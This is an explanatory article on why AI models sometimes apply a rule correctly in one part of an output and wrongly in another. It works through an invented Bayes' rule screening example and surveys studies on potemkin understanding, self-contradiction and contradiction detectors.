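# What it means for trust when an AI model applies a concept correctly and then misapplies it in the same output

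## What does it mean for a model to get a concept right and then wrong in the same output?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. People use such models to write reports, mark exams, analyse companies and summarise medical evidence. Much of that work involves applying one rule to many cases, such as the same formula to each product or the same marking scheme to each answer. Models sometimes apply the rule correctly to one case and incorrectly to the next, in the same document and with no change of tone. This is a problem for trust because readers usually believe the unchecked parts of a document on the basis of the parts that turned out to be correct.

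In an invented example, a health authority asks a model for a report on three screening programmes, each for a different disease. The authority wants to know how likely someone who tests positive for each disease is to have it.

| Programme | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Report's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 9% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 80% | 10% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
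| 3 | 2% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 27.9% |

Prevalence is the share of the screened people who have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy people who test positive all the same. Bayes' rule combines the three. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, a study of how medical students learn to interpret tests, give it in this form:

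chance of disease after a positive test = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Above the division sign stand the people who are ill and test positive. Below it stands everybody who tests positive, ill or healthy. The three sums are:

- Programme 1: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891. Then 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 = 9.2%.
- Programme 2: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, and 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. Then 0.04 ÷ 0.135 = 29.6%.
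- Programme 3: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, and 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. Then 0.019 ÷ 0.068 = 27.9%.

Of 1,000 people in programme 3, 20 are ill and 19 of them test positive, while 980 are healthy and 49 of them test positive. So 68 people test positive, but only 19 of them are ill. According to the report, each of the 68 is almost certainly ill.

Physicians also make this mistake, reporting a test's sensitivity as the chance of disease (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). When Feufel and colleagues gave 577 final-year medical students a problem of this type in percentages, only about a third solved it before training. The report is odd because it has two correct answers above the wrong one. A person who confuses sensitivity with the chance of disease would probably have written 90% and 80% for the first two programmes. A leading model of late 2026 is unlikely to fail on sums this small, but the example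 is kept small so that anyone can check it by hand.

### Uneven application and self-contradiction

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) defines a concept as a reusable rule, category or principle that determines what counts as a correct case across many situations. Bayes' rule fits this definition, but a single fact or a broad topic such as medicine does not. An application is one use of a concept on one case, so the report contains three applications of Bayes' rule. The three calculations are analogous parts, meaning parts of an output that should follow the same rule. The right-hand column of the table gives the ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of the model.

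Uneven application means following a rule in one part of an output and breaking it in an analogous part. It differs from self-contradiction, in which a model produces two statements that cannot both be true. Mündler, He and colleagues point out in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (2023) that two sentences can contradict each other only if they describe the same subject. In one of their examples, a model describing the computer scientist William T. Freeman dated his birth to August 1955 and, in response to a separate query, to 1960. A reader can tell that at least one of these dates is wrong without knowing when Freeman was born.

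The screening report applies the rule correctly twice and incorrectly once, but no two of its sentences conflict, so a reader can't find the error by looking for a contradiction. Its three answers concern three diseases, and 9.2% for one disease is compatible with 95% for another. With the test from programme 3, 95% would be the right answer if half of the people screened were ill.

The report does contradict itself indirectly, because the inputs it states for programme 3, combined with Bayes' rule, rule out 95%. But a reader has to do the calculation to see this, and by then they already have the correct answer.

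The two failures often occur together in real documents. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on commercial tasks, describes investment reports that contradicted themselves by putting a company's total market at $50 billion in the summary and $80 billion in the analysis. Other reports gave a company an obtainable market larger than the serviceable market that is supposed to contain it. Each paragraph looked plausible, and readers could see the errors only by reading the whole report. *ReportLogic* (2026), which assesses the logic of AI-written research reports, found numbers that were individually reasonable but that the model had never reconciled with each other.

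A case in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) is closer to the screening example. Models had to score companies by averaging two indicators, and several of the "averages" fell outside the range between the two. Because a true average can't do that, a reader can spot the error without calculating the right score. These cases show that the failure occurs in professional work, but they are weak evidence of how often, since *ReportLogic*, for example, took its cases from reports that frequently lost in comparisons with others.

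### Four things that go by the name of inconsistency

Studies of this subject are hard to compare, partly because researchers have not agreed on what "consistency" means. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson et al., 2025) surveyed the literature from 2019 on and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. The word commonly refers to four different comparisons: between parts of one output, between repeated runs, between answers to rewordings of a question, and between producing an answer and judging it.

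The screening report calls for a comparison between parts of one output. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) made this comparison for more than 50 models in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, using tasks whose long answers a program can check piece by piece. One task gives the model a long string of DNA letters and a fixed rule that swaps A with T and C with G. On average, only 37.8% of the letters the models wrote were correct, compared with 68.0% on a task that required predicting the output of computer code. The low score overstates how often models broke the rule, because Amit and colleagues match letters strictly by position. A model that skips one letter and then applies the rule perfectly will still score badly from there on.

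Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, separates these possibilities. His models copy out a meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules, and his method realigns each answer with the correct one before scoring it. A model can then fail by losing its place, by executing a rule wrongly, or by changing a word that no rule concerns, which he calls a misfire. Kutomanov reports an independent analysis of answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Among the answers in which the model had changed words it should have left alone, 66% contained every replacement that the rules did require. Someone who checked only the required replacements would have given those answers full marks. (The analysis covered only the 38% of answers whose line structure had survived, so it leans towards the less damaged ones.)

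Variation between repeated runs is different from inconsistency within one output, because runs can differ without any of them containing an error. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the company sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. The company got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. The texts differed because the number of other requests the server handles at the same moment changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

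Researchers also reword a question to see whether the answer changes. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), which tested models on Chinese rules for reproductive medicine, checked for conflicting answers by including two questions about the same legal limit on the use of one donor's sperm. The paper treats conflict within a single response as a separate and more severe failure. In its example, one of the best models selected two conditions for egg donation that the regulations make mutually exclusive.

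Mancoridis and Hitzig compare producing with judging in ten models, using 491 concepts. They ask a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then ask it in a second query to solve the question it wrote. The model may fail to pick "none of the above". Chance variation probably explains little of this, because when they repeated 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92.3% of the runs matched the most common outcome.

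Most published measurements compare a model's responses to separate queries. Mancoridis and Hitzig do this, as do the potemkin experiments, in which models that can define a concept go on to misuse it. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) also compares separate queries. It describes what it calls norm inconsistency, the published concept closest to uneven application. The study showed home-surveillance videos to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. A model might recommend calling the police for a theft in one neighbourhood and advise against it for a very similar theft in another.

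Rates from separate queries do not carry over directly to a single document. In the screening report, the model has the first two calculations in its input when it generates the third, which it would not have in a separate query. They might help, as worked examples do, or they might interfere. *Judged in Company* (2026) shows that when models graded many items in one prompt, 11–22% of the decisions changed if the same items were grouped with different ones, although overall accuracy changed too little for most validation checks to detect. A rate from separate queries is therefore evidence that a model's grasp of a concept is inconsistent, but only a rough guide to how many errors one report will contain.

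### How the text comes about, and what a reader can check

A model writes its output one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook). A token with score *u* has probability exp(*u*/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Picking a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. In the textbook's simplified example, with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1.

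When the model reaches the answer for programme 3, "27.9" and "95" may both have some probability, "95" because the request gives it as the test's sensitivity. If sampling produces "95", the model generates every later sentence from text that includes that figure, and a remark about how reliable the test is would fit after it. A low temperature makes the choice less random, but the error remains if "95" is the most probable continuation. This procedure also has no step that compares the third figure with the first two. Many current models write out long working before they answer, which can include such a comparison, but they generate that working token by token too.

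The reader of the finished report sees three figures in the same format. They can check three programmes in a few minutes, but may be unable to check three hundred, or to check any if they haven't mastered the rule. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses of language models, observes that ground truth is usually unavailable for each new case in deployment. A test score then gives an expected error rate but doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. If each item in a ten-item output has a 90% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole output has only about a 35% chance of being free of error (0.9^10).

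The answer depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which is a strong one. Consider outputs of ten items each, with 90% of all items correct. If errors always came together, so that an output was either entirely right or entirely wrong, 90% of outputs would be flawless, and one correct item would show that the other nine were correct too. If every output instead contained exactly one error, the accuracy per item would still be 90%, but no output would be flawless, and nine correct items would mean that the tenth was wrong. A reader who knows only the average accuracy cannot tell which case applies to the report, and so has to infer the quality of the unchecked parts from the checked ones.

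How far do the correct answers for programmes 1 and 2 justify believing the answer for programme 3? If they justify little, can a reader who doesn't already know any of the right answers use an easy and useful form of oversight, comparing the three calculations to find the one that breaks the pattern?

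## How often do models grasp a concept in one task and fail it in the next?

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked why a teacher can usually expect a student who has solved two problems correctly to solve a third, and whether we can expect the same of models. The models they tested defined concepts correctly almost every time, then misused the same concepts in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the tasks. Each task was a separate query, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often a model makes such errors within a single document.

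### Why an exam can test people but not models

Mancoridis and colleagues begin with the set X of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For the haiku, a three-line poem of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, X contains every poem that might be a haiku and every attempt at a definition. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct, and understanding the concept means having that interpretation.

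No examiner can compare a person's interpretation of a concept, *f*, with the correct one, *f*\*, on every string. Exams need only a few strings because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of systematic ways. Somebody who believes that the middle line of a haiku has 8 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one poem is enough to expose the mistake. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold, right and wrong. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that any *f* in F_h that agrees with *f*\* on all of S must equal *f*\*, so a person who answers the keystone questions correctly has none of the human misunderstandings.

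Suppose people handle positive test results in only two ways, by applying Bayes' rule or by reporting the sensitivity. Any question on which the two methods give different answers is then a keystone. Programme 1 in the screening report is one, and a person who answers 9.2% will get programme 3 right too. But a model might use a third method that gives the same answers as Bayes' rule on the first two programmes and a different answer on the third. Examiners haven't designed questions to detect this method because people don't use it.

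Let F_l be the set of interpretations that models can hold. If F_l = F_h, a keystone tests a model as well as it tests a person. If F_l contains interpretations outside F_h, a model may answer all of S correctly while its *f* differs from *f*\*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the legend, and they call each string that such a model gets wrong a potemkin. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on another sample from the same exam, but it no longer follows that the model can use the concept elsewhere.

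The definition is a simplification because it treats a model as having one fixed interpretation of a concept. A model that samples its words can classify a poem as a haiku in one query and classify the same poem as not a haiku in the next.

Models do sometimes form interpretations that would hardly occur to a person. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models the ConceptARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle, which is how a human participant described it. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, wrote a different rule: find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return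 the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gave the correct answer, although the numbering of the colours is arbitrary. Anyone who saw only the answer would have concluded that the model had looked for the middle.

### Defining a concept and using it

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct.

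Each model then had to use the concepts it had correctly defined. In the classification task, it had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, and in the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, fails to produce words that rhyme, and then acknowledges when asked that they don't.

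The potemkin rate measures how often a model failed these tasks after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. A model that guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rate to give a guesser a score of 1. The models actually misclassified about 27% of the examples, while they failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks.

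The results behind these averages vary widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of those on psychological biases. The game-theory requests were demanding. One required a 3-by-3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes with no number used twice. A model could fail to build such a table without lacking the concept of Pareto optimality. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the editing rate depends heavily on that field.

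*CORE* (2025), a paper on training models in mathematics, tested whether a model that had failed an exercise could describe the concept behind it. In most cases the model gave the definition and properties correctly, so many of the failures were not failures to recall the rule. Because the test covered only failed exercises, it can't show how often a model that knows a theorem misapplies it.

Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding, since a teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that she understands it. So they simulated longer tests in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. They counted the model as understanding the concept if it then classified ten more examples correctly. Adding examples to the test brought only modest gains.

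This result is the closest in the paper to the screening report, where two correct applications precede the wrong one. However, the standard is strict, since a model that makes independent errors on 27.5% of questions gets ten in a row right only 4% of the time (0.725^10). Small gains by this standard don't mean that earlier correct answers are worthless as evidence.

### Would people have done better?

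Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so we don't know how people would have scored. The lack of a human comparison is the main complaint in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. In reply to the worry that the tasks were too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues present selected failures that a person who understood the concept would not make. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that such failures happen but not that they are common.

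People also fail on tasks that look easy. In the data that Beger and colleagues used, participants solved 73% of the ConceptARC puzzles, which the designers meant to be simple for humans.

The lack of human scores for comparison weakens the claim that the models' pattern of errors is unlike people's. It matters less to someone who has to rely on a model's work because, however people would have scored, a model's correct definition was a poor predictor of whether it would then use the concept correctly.

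The LessWrong post also objects to the doubling, with some reason, since a rate of 0.55 is easy to misread. But it then halves all three columns and gets a 20% failure rate for generation and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the first column, so the rate for those two tasks should remain 40%.

The labels are a more serious source of doubt. For the psychological biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged each post, and the majority verdict was treated as the right answer. Competent people can disagree about whether an anonymous stranger shows "naive cynicism", so some of the models' errors may be disagreements of that kind. The error rates are consistent with this. Averaged over the seven models, and with the doubling undone, the classification error is about 35% for psychological biases,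 27% for literary techniques and 21% for game theory. DeepSeek-R1 got only 9% wrong in game theory but 41% wrong in psychology.

The error rate of about a fifth in game theory is the most reliable of the classification results. Grading mistakes are unlikely to explain it, because game theory has exact definitions and doctoral students in economics wrote the examples.

### Models that grade themselves

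Expert marking is slow, so Mancoridis and colleagues also built a procedure that doesn't need it. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. In a new query, the same model judges whether each answer is correct. A lenient judge could approve everything, so the model also rewrites answers to include a subtle error, which the judge should reject. The score is the share of verdicts that differ from the expected one, again doubled. It averaged 0.62, so about 31% of the verdicts differed.

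The paper calls this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. Whenever the judge rejects an answer, the model has misapplied the concept, either when it answered (if the answer was wrong) or when it judged (if the answer was right). A wrong answer that the judge approves is not counted, so the true rate can only be higher.

In one of the paper's examples of the second case, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and answered that the two are third cousins. In the next query, Claude did not agree with this answer, even though the answer was correct, since the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins.

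The argument for a lower bound has gaps. The judge is told to pass an answer only if it is completely correct, including the reasoning, so it may reject an answer over a slip unrelated to the concept. And if the model fails to plant the subtle error, the judge rightly approves the answer but the procedure still records a potemkin, even though the model may only have failed to follow an instruction.

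The bound also covers two attempts at once, answering and judging. Suppose a model answers wrongly with probability *e* and independently misjudges with the same probability. The judge then rejects an ordinary answer with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which reaches 31% when *e* is about 19%. So even if the bound holds, it limits the share of pairs that contain a mistake, and the chance that any one application is wrong could be well below 31%.

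A simpler test measures what Mancoridis and colleagues call incoherence. They asked nine models to write five true and five false instances of each of the 32 concepts, then asked them in a separate query whether each was a true instance. The doubled scores range from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, with 0.22 overall. In the table, all five measures are percentages of failures, without the doubling.

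| Model | Wrong classification | Failed generation | Failed editing | Disagreed with own example | Unexpected verdict in self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 | 41 |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 23 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 | 25 |
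| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 | 41 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8 | 33 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 1.5 | 33 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 | 11 | 31 |

The two high scores for incoherence come largely from game theory. Claude-3.5's judgments there conflicted with 52% of its own examples, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing, and GPT-4o's conflicted with 44%. On psychological biases, the rates were 22% for Claude-3.5 and 19% for GPT-4o.

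DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3-mini are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Two of the three have the lowest incoherence scores in the table. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. R1 disagreed with its own examples less often and classified slightly better, but it failed more of the edits and made more errors in self-grading. Reasoning before answering seems to make a model agree with itself more without making its use of the concept reliably correct. Models can also be consistent without it, since Gemini-2.0, which is not a reasoning model, had a lower incoherence score than o1-mini.

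The LessWrong post reports the same split and leaves the cause as an open question. The instruction to mark strictly may partly explain it, because a model that examines an answer at length has more chances to find a fault in it. No experiment has separated the effect of that instruction from a real weakness in using the concept.

### Easy questions, simple orderings and bets

The potemkin experiments compare stating a rule with using it, but researchers have found similar gaps between other pairs of tasks. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model that solves a hard problem can be relied on to solve an easier one. Its test, ConsisEval, has 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Solving the hard question in each pair takes every step of the easy one and more. For example, suppose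 John has 2 houses with 3 bedrooms each. The easy question is how many bedrooms there are. The hard question is how many windows there are if every bedroom has 2.

They sampled repeated answers to estimate the chance P(a) that a model solves the easy question of a pair and the chance P(b) that it solves the hard one. The consistency score is the chance of a correct easy answer given a correct hard answer:

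consistency score = sum of P(a) × P(b) over all pairs ÷ sum of P(b) over all pairs

A model might solve the easy question in one pair 95% of the time and the hard one 90% of the time, but in a second pair solve them only 60% and 30% of the time. The score is then (0.855 + 0.18) ÷ 1.2, or about 86%. This is higher than the average easy accuracy of 77.5% because most of the correct hard answers come from the first pair, where the model also does better on the easy question.

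GPT-4 Turbo had the best score, 92.2% averaged over the three fields, which means it failed the easier version of a question about 8% of the time after solving the harder one. The weakest model, Baichuan2-7B, scored 51.0%. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo solved 85.5% of the easy questions overall and 88.1% of those whose harder version it had solved, so it was only slightly more likely to solve an easy question after solving the harder one.

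Some of the slips were trivial. In one, GPT-4 correctly worked out that it needed the time someone spent dancing on Tuesday, but then used Thursday's time in the calculation. Yang and colleagues did not test people. They put the human score at 100% in theory, assuming nobody is ever careless. The observation has since become common, and *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) repeats it, citing their work.

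Even on simpler tasks, models give answers that cannot all be true. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) took every pair in a set and asked twelve models which of two people or events came first, or which of two American cities lies further north. If a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, no order fits its answers. The inconsistency score is the share of comparisons that contradict the best-fitting order. Finding that order exactly takes too much computation, so the researchers approximate it, which makes the score an upper bound.

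DeepSeek-R1 had an inconsistency rate of 9.5% on a set of ancient dates and about 1% on a set of recent ones, while GPT-4o's rates were 13.7% and 1.1%. Both sets rely on the same rule, that if A came before B and B came before C, then A came before C, so a model's consistency depends on how well it knows the facts. Smaller models were far less consistent, and no model was consistent throughout.

Lin and colleagues also report results for a family tree of 11 people, in which models had to work out all relationships from ten given ones. GPT-4o got 13.7% wrong, DeepSeek-R1 9.8% and o4-mini 2.0%. These are ordinary error rates, because the given facts settle every answer, but some of the errors were also contradictions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

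A model can also act against its own estimate. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to estimate the probability of events in open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It then showed them the market's probability and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that estimates an event at 40% when the market puts it at 60% should bet against it. No model bet on the side its estimate favoured in more than 79% of cases in any setting, and the GPT models chose the wrong side in most cases.

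Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they had some grasp of the principle. Deference to the market doesn't explain the result, because a model that moved part of the way from its own estimate towards the market's would still bet on the same side, only less. Some of the result might come from models simply backing the more likely outcome. A model that estimates a 60% chance when the market price implies 80% should bet against the event, but a model following that rule would bet for it. Pal and colleagues count that as a bet against the model's belief, but it could equally be a misapplied rule about betting.

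The same researchers tested whether models follow Bayes' rule. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements and asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest in the next turn and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without the disease, and used the answers to calculate what the second probability should have been. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, missed the calculated figure by about 24 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed it by about 50. For every model except GPT-4o, the calculated figure predicted the real diagnosis better than the probability the model gave directly. This suggests that the models combined their estimates badly, since the estimates were good enough to improve predictions even though it is hard to put a probability on a set of measurements.

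### What has changed with newer models

Companies released most of these models in 2024 and the first half of 2025, and part of the gap has closed since. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests whether models can carry out the methods of expert investors as well as describe them. In a pilot, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models of that period scored 16 percentage points lower on carrying out the methods than on describing them. With current models, the drop disappeared in overall scores but came back under stricter marking. On carrying out a method, frontier models scored 0.91 to 0.93 overall but only 0.77 when the marking followed the decision procedure gate by gate. Cheaper models often recognised that some criterion ruled an investment out without identifying which one.

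*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which had models compete in a simulated market, found a larger gap in small models. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and with one prompting method it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, each in 25.9% of cases. The paper treats the gap as closed in that condition, but its table still lists a gap of 14.8%, which suggests that some of the correct descriptions and correct actions came from different cases.

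Larger recent models also perform unevenly from test to test. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten of them, including GPT-5.2, whose agreement with its own output, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.13 on the "none of the above" test to 0.96 on another.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), which presents 1,600 newly generated puzzles of the ConceptARC type. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids that all follow the same rule, and the model answers with one grid per response. The best of eight open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%, so one correct grid was weak evidence that the model would follow the rule throughout.

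Faulty or impossible grids are not the main reason for these failures. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were ambiguous or inconsistent. In 68.9% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model, so Qwen3.5-27B failed many grids that some model could solve. The other 31% of puzzles include at least one grid that no model solved, and difficulty may well explain some of the failures there.

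A model may also get a few grids right with only part of the rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% with 24 examples. A solver that has seen few examples can settle on a wrong rule that happens to work for some grids, much like the model that picked the second smallest number, and then fail on later grids because it keeps applying that rule.

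The study covers open-weight models only, and the best closed models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### A rule and its application in the same answer

In one of the few studies to look within a single output, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state each puzzle's rule and produce the finished grid in the same answer. They compared the two by hand and found that the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct.

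This gap is much smaller than the one between definition and use in the potemkin experiments. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it makes sense that a model would follow a rule better when the rule is already in the text it is continuing. The small gap also means that many wrong grids came from a wrong rule that the model applied correctly, so a reader who compared the rule with the grid would have found no mismatch.

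When the models received the puzzles as images, without programming tools, o3's accuracy at medium effort fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, but a substantial share of the stated rules were still the intended ones. Accuracy fell partly because the models misjudged the size of the grid, so they could apply the right rule to the wrong input. The equivalent in the screening report would be stating Bayes' rule correctly and then calculating with a misread prevalence.

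Each of these answers contained one rule and one application. The study was not designed to test whether a model that follows its rule once will follow it again in the same text.

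## How often does one text contradict itself, and how well can software find the contradiction?

Self-contradiction is easier to count than uneven application of a concept, because a researcher can find it without knowing the rule or working out the right answers. Several groups have built software that looks for pairs of conflicting statements.

The best-known rate, 17.7% of sentences, does not measure contradictions visible in a finished text. For long stories by recent models, published counts range from about one error per eleven stories to eight or nine in a single 10,000-word story. Much of that difference probably comes from the software used to count the errors.

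### Asking the model for the same sentence again

Mündler and colleagues start from an ordinary text. They ask a model to describe a person or thing, which produces about ten sentences, and then put each sentence through three steps:

1. **Trigger.** A small program reduces the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and deletes the object. The model sees the text that came before the sentence, plus the two remaining pieces, and fills in the blank without seeing its original answer.
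2. **Detect.** In a separate query, a model reads both sentences, explains whether they conflict, and then answers yes or no.
3. **Revise.** If the answer is yes, a model rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting details. The software repeats the process for three rounds and deletes any sentence that still conflicts.

The revised sentence about William T. Freeman, whose birth date was given as both 1955 and 1960, says only that he was born in the United States. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both dates were wrong, and the method removed a false date without access to the true one.

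The 2023 study covers four models of that time, each of which wrote three descriptions of 30 subjects. Two people independently judged every pair of sentences and then settled their differences. ChatGPT's second attempt contradicted 17.7% of its original sentences. The rate was 15.7% for GPT-4 and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, the weakest of the four. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false, and the annotators could not resolve 35.2% of the contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search.

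The model generated the second sentence separately, and that sentence never appeared in the description. The 17.7% is therefore the share of sentences that the model would contradict if someone asked it again. The study did not measure how often two sentences in the finished description conflict. The paper's summary is easy to misread on this point because it reports self-contradictions in 17.7% of all sentences ChatGPT produced. *Know When to Stop* (2026), a paper on cutting short unproductive reasoning, repeats the figure in that form to justify looking for contradictions within a single chain of reasoning.

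When ChatGPT contradicts one of its sentences on a second attempt, the original sentence is probably false. At least one of two contradictory sentences must be false, and in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions both were. If the original was the false one in half of the remaining cases, it was false about 82% of the time overall.

Finding the conflicts is a separate task, and researchers usually score it with two measures. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are real contradictions. Recall is the share of the real contradictions that set off an alarm. F1 combines them:

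F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases. The table shows how four detectors did on the sentence pairs that ChatGPT wrote.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% | 86.5% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
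| Llama2-70B-Chat | 95.3% | 45.8% | 61.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 90.0% | 25.1% | 39.3% |

When ChatGPT was the detector, its F1 was between 78.6% and 83.7% for text from each of the four models, hence the paper's headline figure of about 80%. The weak detectors rarely raised a false alarm but missed most of the contradictions, so a clean result from Vicuna would have been little evidence that a text had none.

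Detection also used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description, because each check includes the text before the sentence being checked. The cost per description was still only about four cents at 2023 prices, but the total length of the prompts grows with the square of the text's length, so a long report would cost far more per page.

### Asking about each fact

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, November 2025) describes a related method, ConFactCheck. It picks out the key facts in each sentence of a text, mainly names, dates and numbers. A small model writes a question that each fact answers. A language model then answers the questions, and a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compares the new answers with the original facts. In the paper's example, a text states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Asked for the years, the model answers 1978, 1986 and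 2022, so the software flags the years but not "Argentina".

When a fact matches, the software also checks the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at the point where the model repeated the fact. If the probabilities are close to equal, the model could easily have written something else, so the software flags the fact anyway. This check raised the scores by 1% to 18%.

Like Mündler and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues compared separate queries rather than two places in one text. They used errors that nobody had planted, in answers to three sets of factual questions and in 238 biographies that GPT-3 had written and people had marked sentence by sentence. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision over all the thresholds at which it could raise an alarm. With two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the scores ranged from 0.66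 to 0.86.

On this measure, a detector that flags answers at random scores about as high as the share of answers that are wrong, and these small models were wrong very often. Gupta and colleagues give that share for three other models, from the Phi-3 family. The smallest answered 65% of one set of questions wrongly, and ConFactCheck scored 0.69 on its answers, barely better than chance. Across all nine combinations of model and question set, the score exceeded the share of wrong answers by 0.04 to 0.17.

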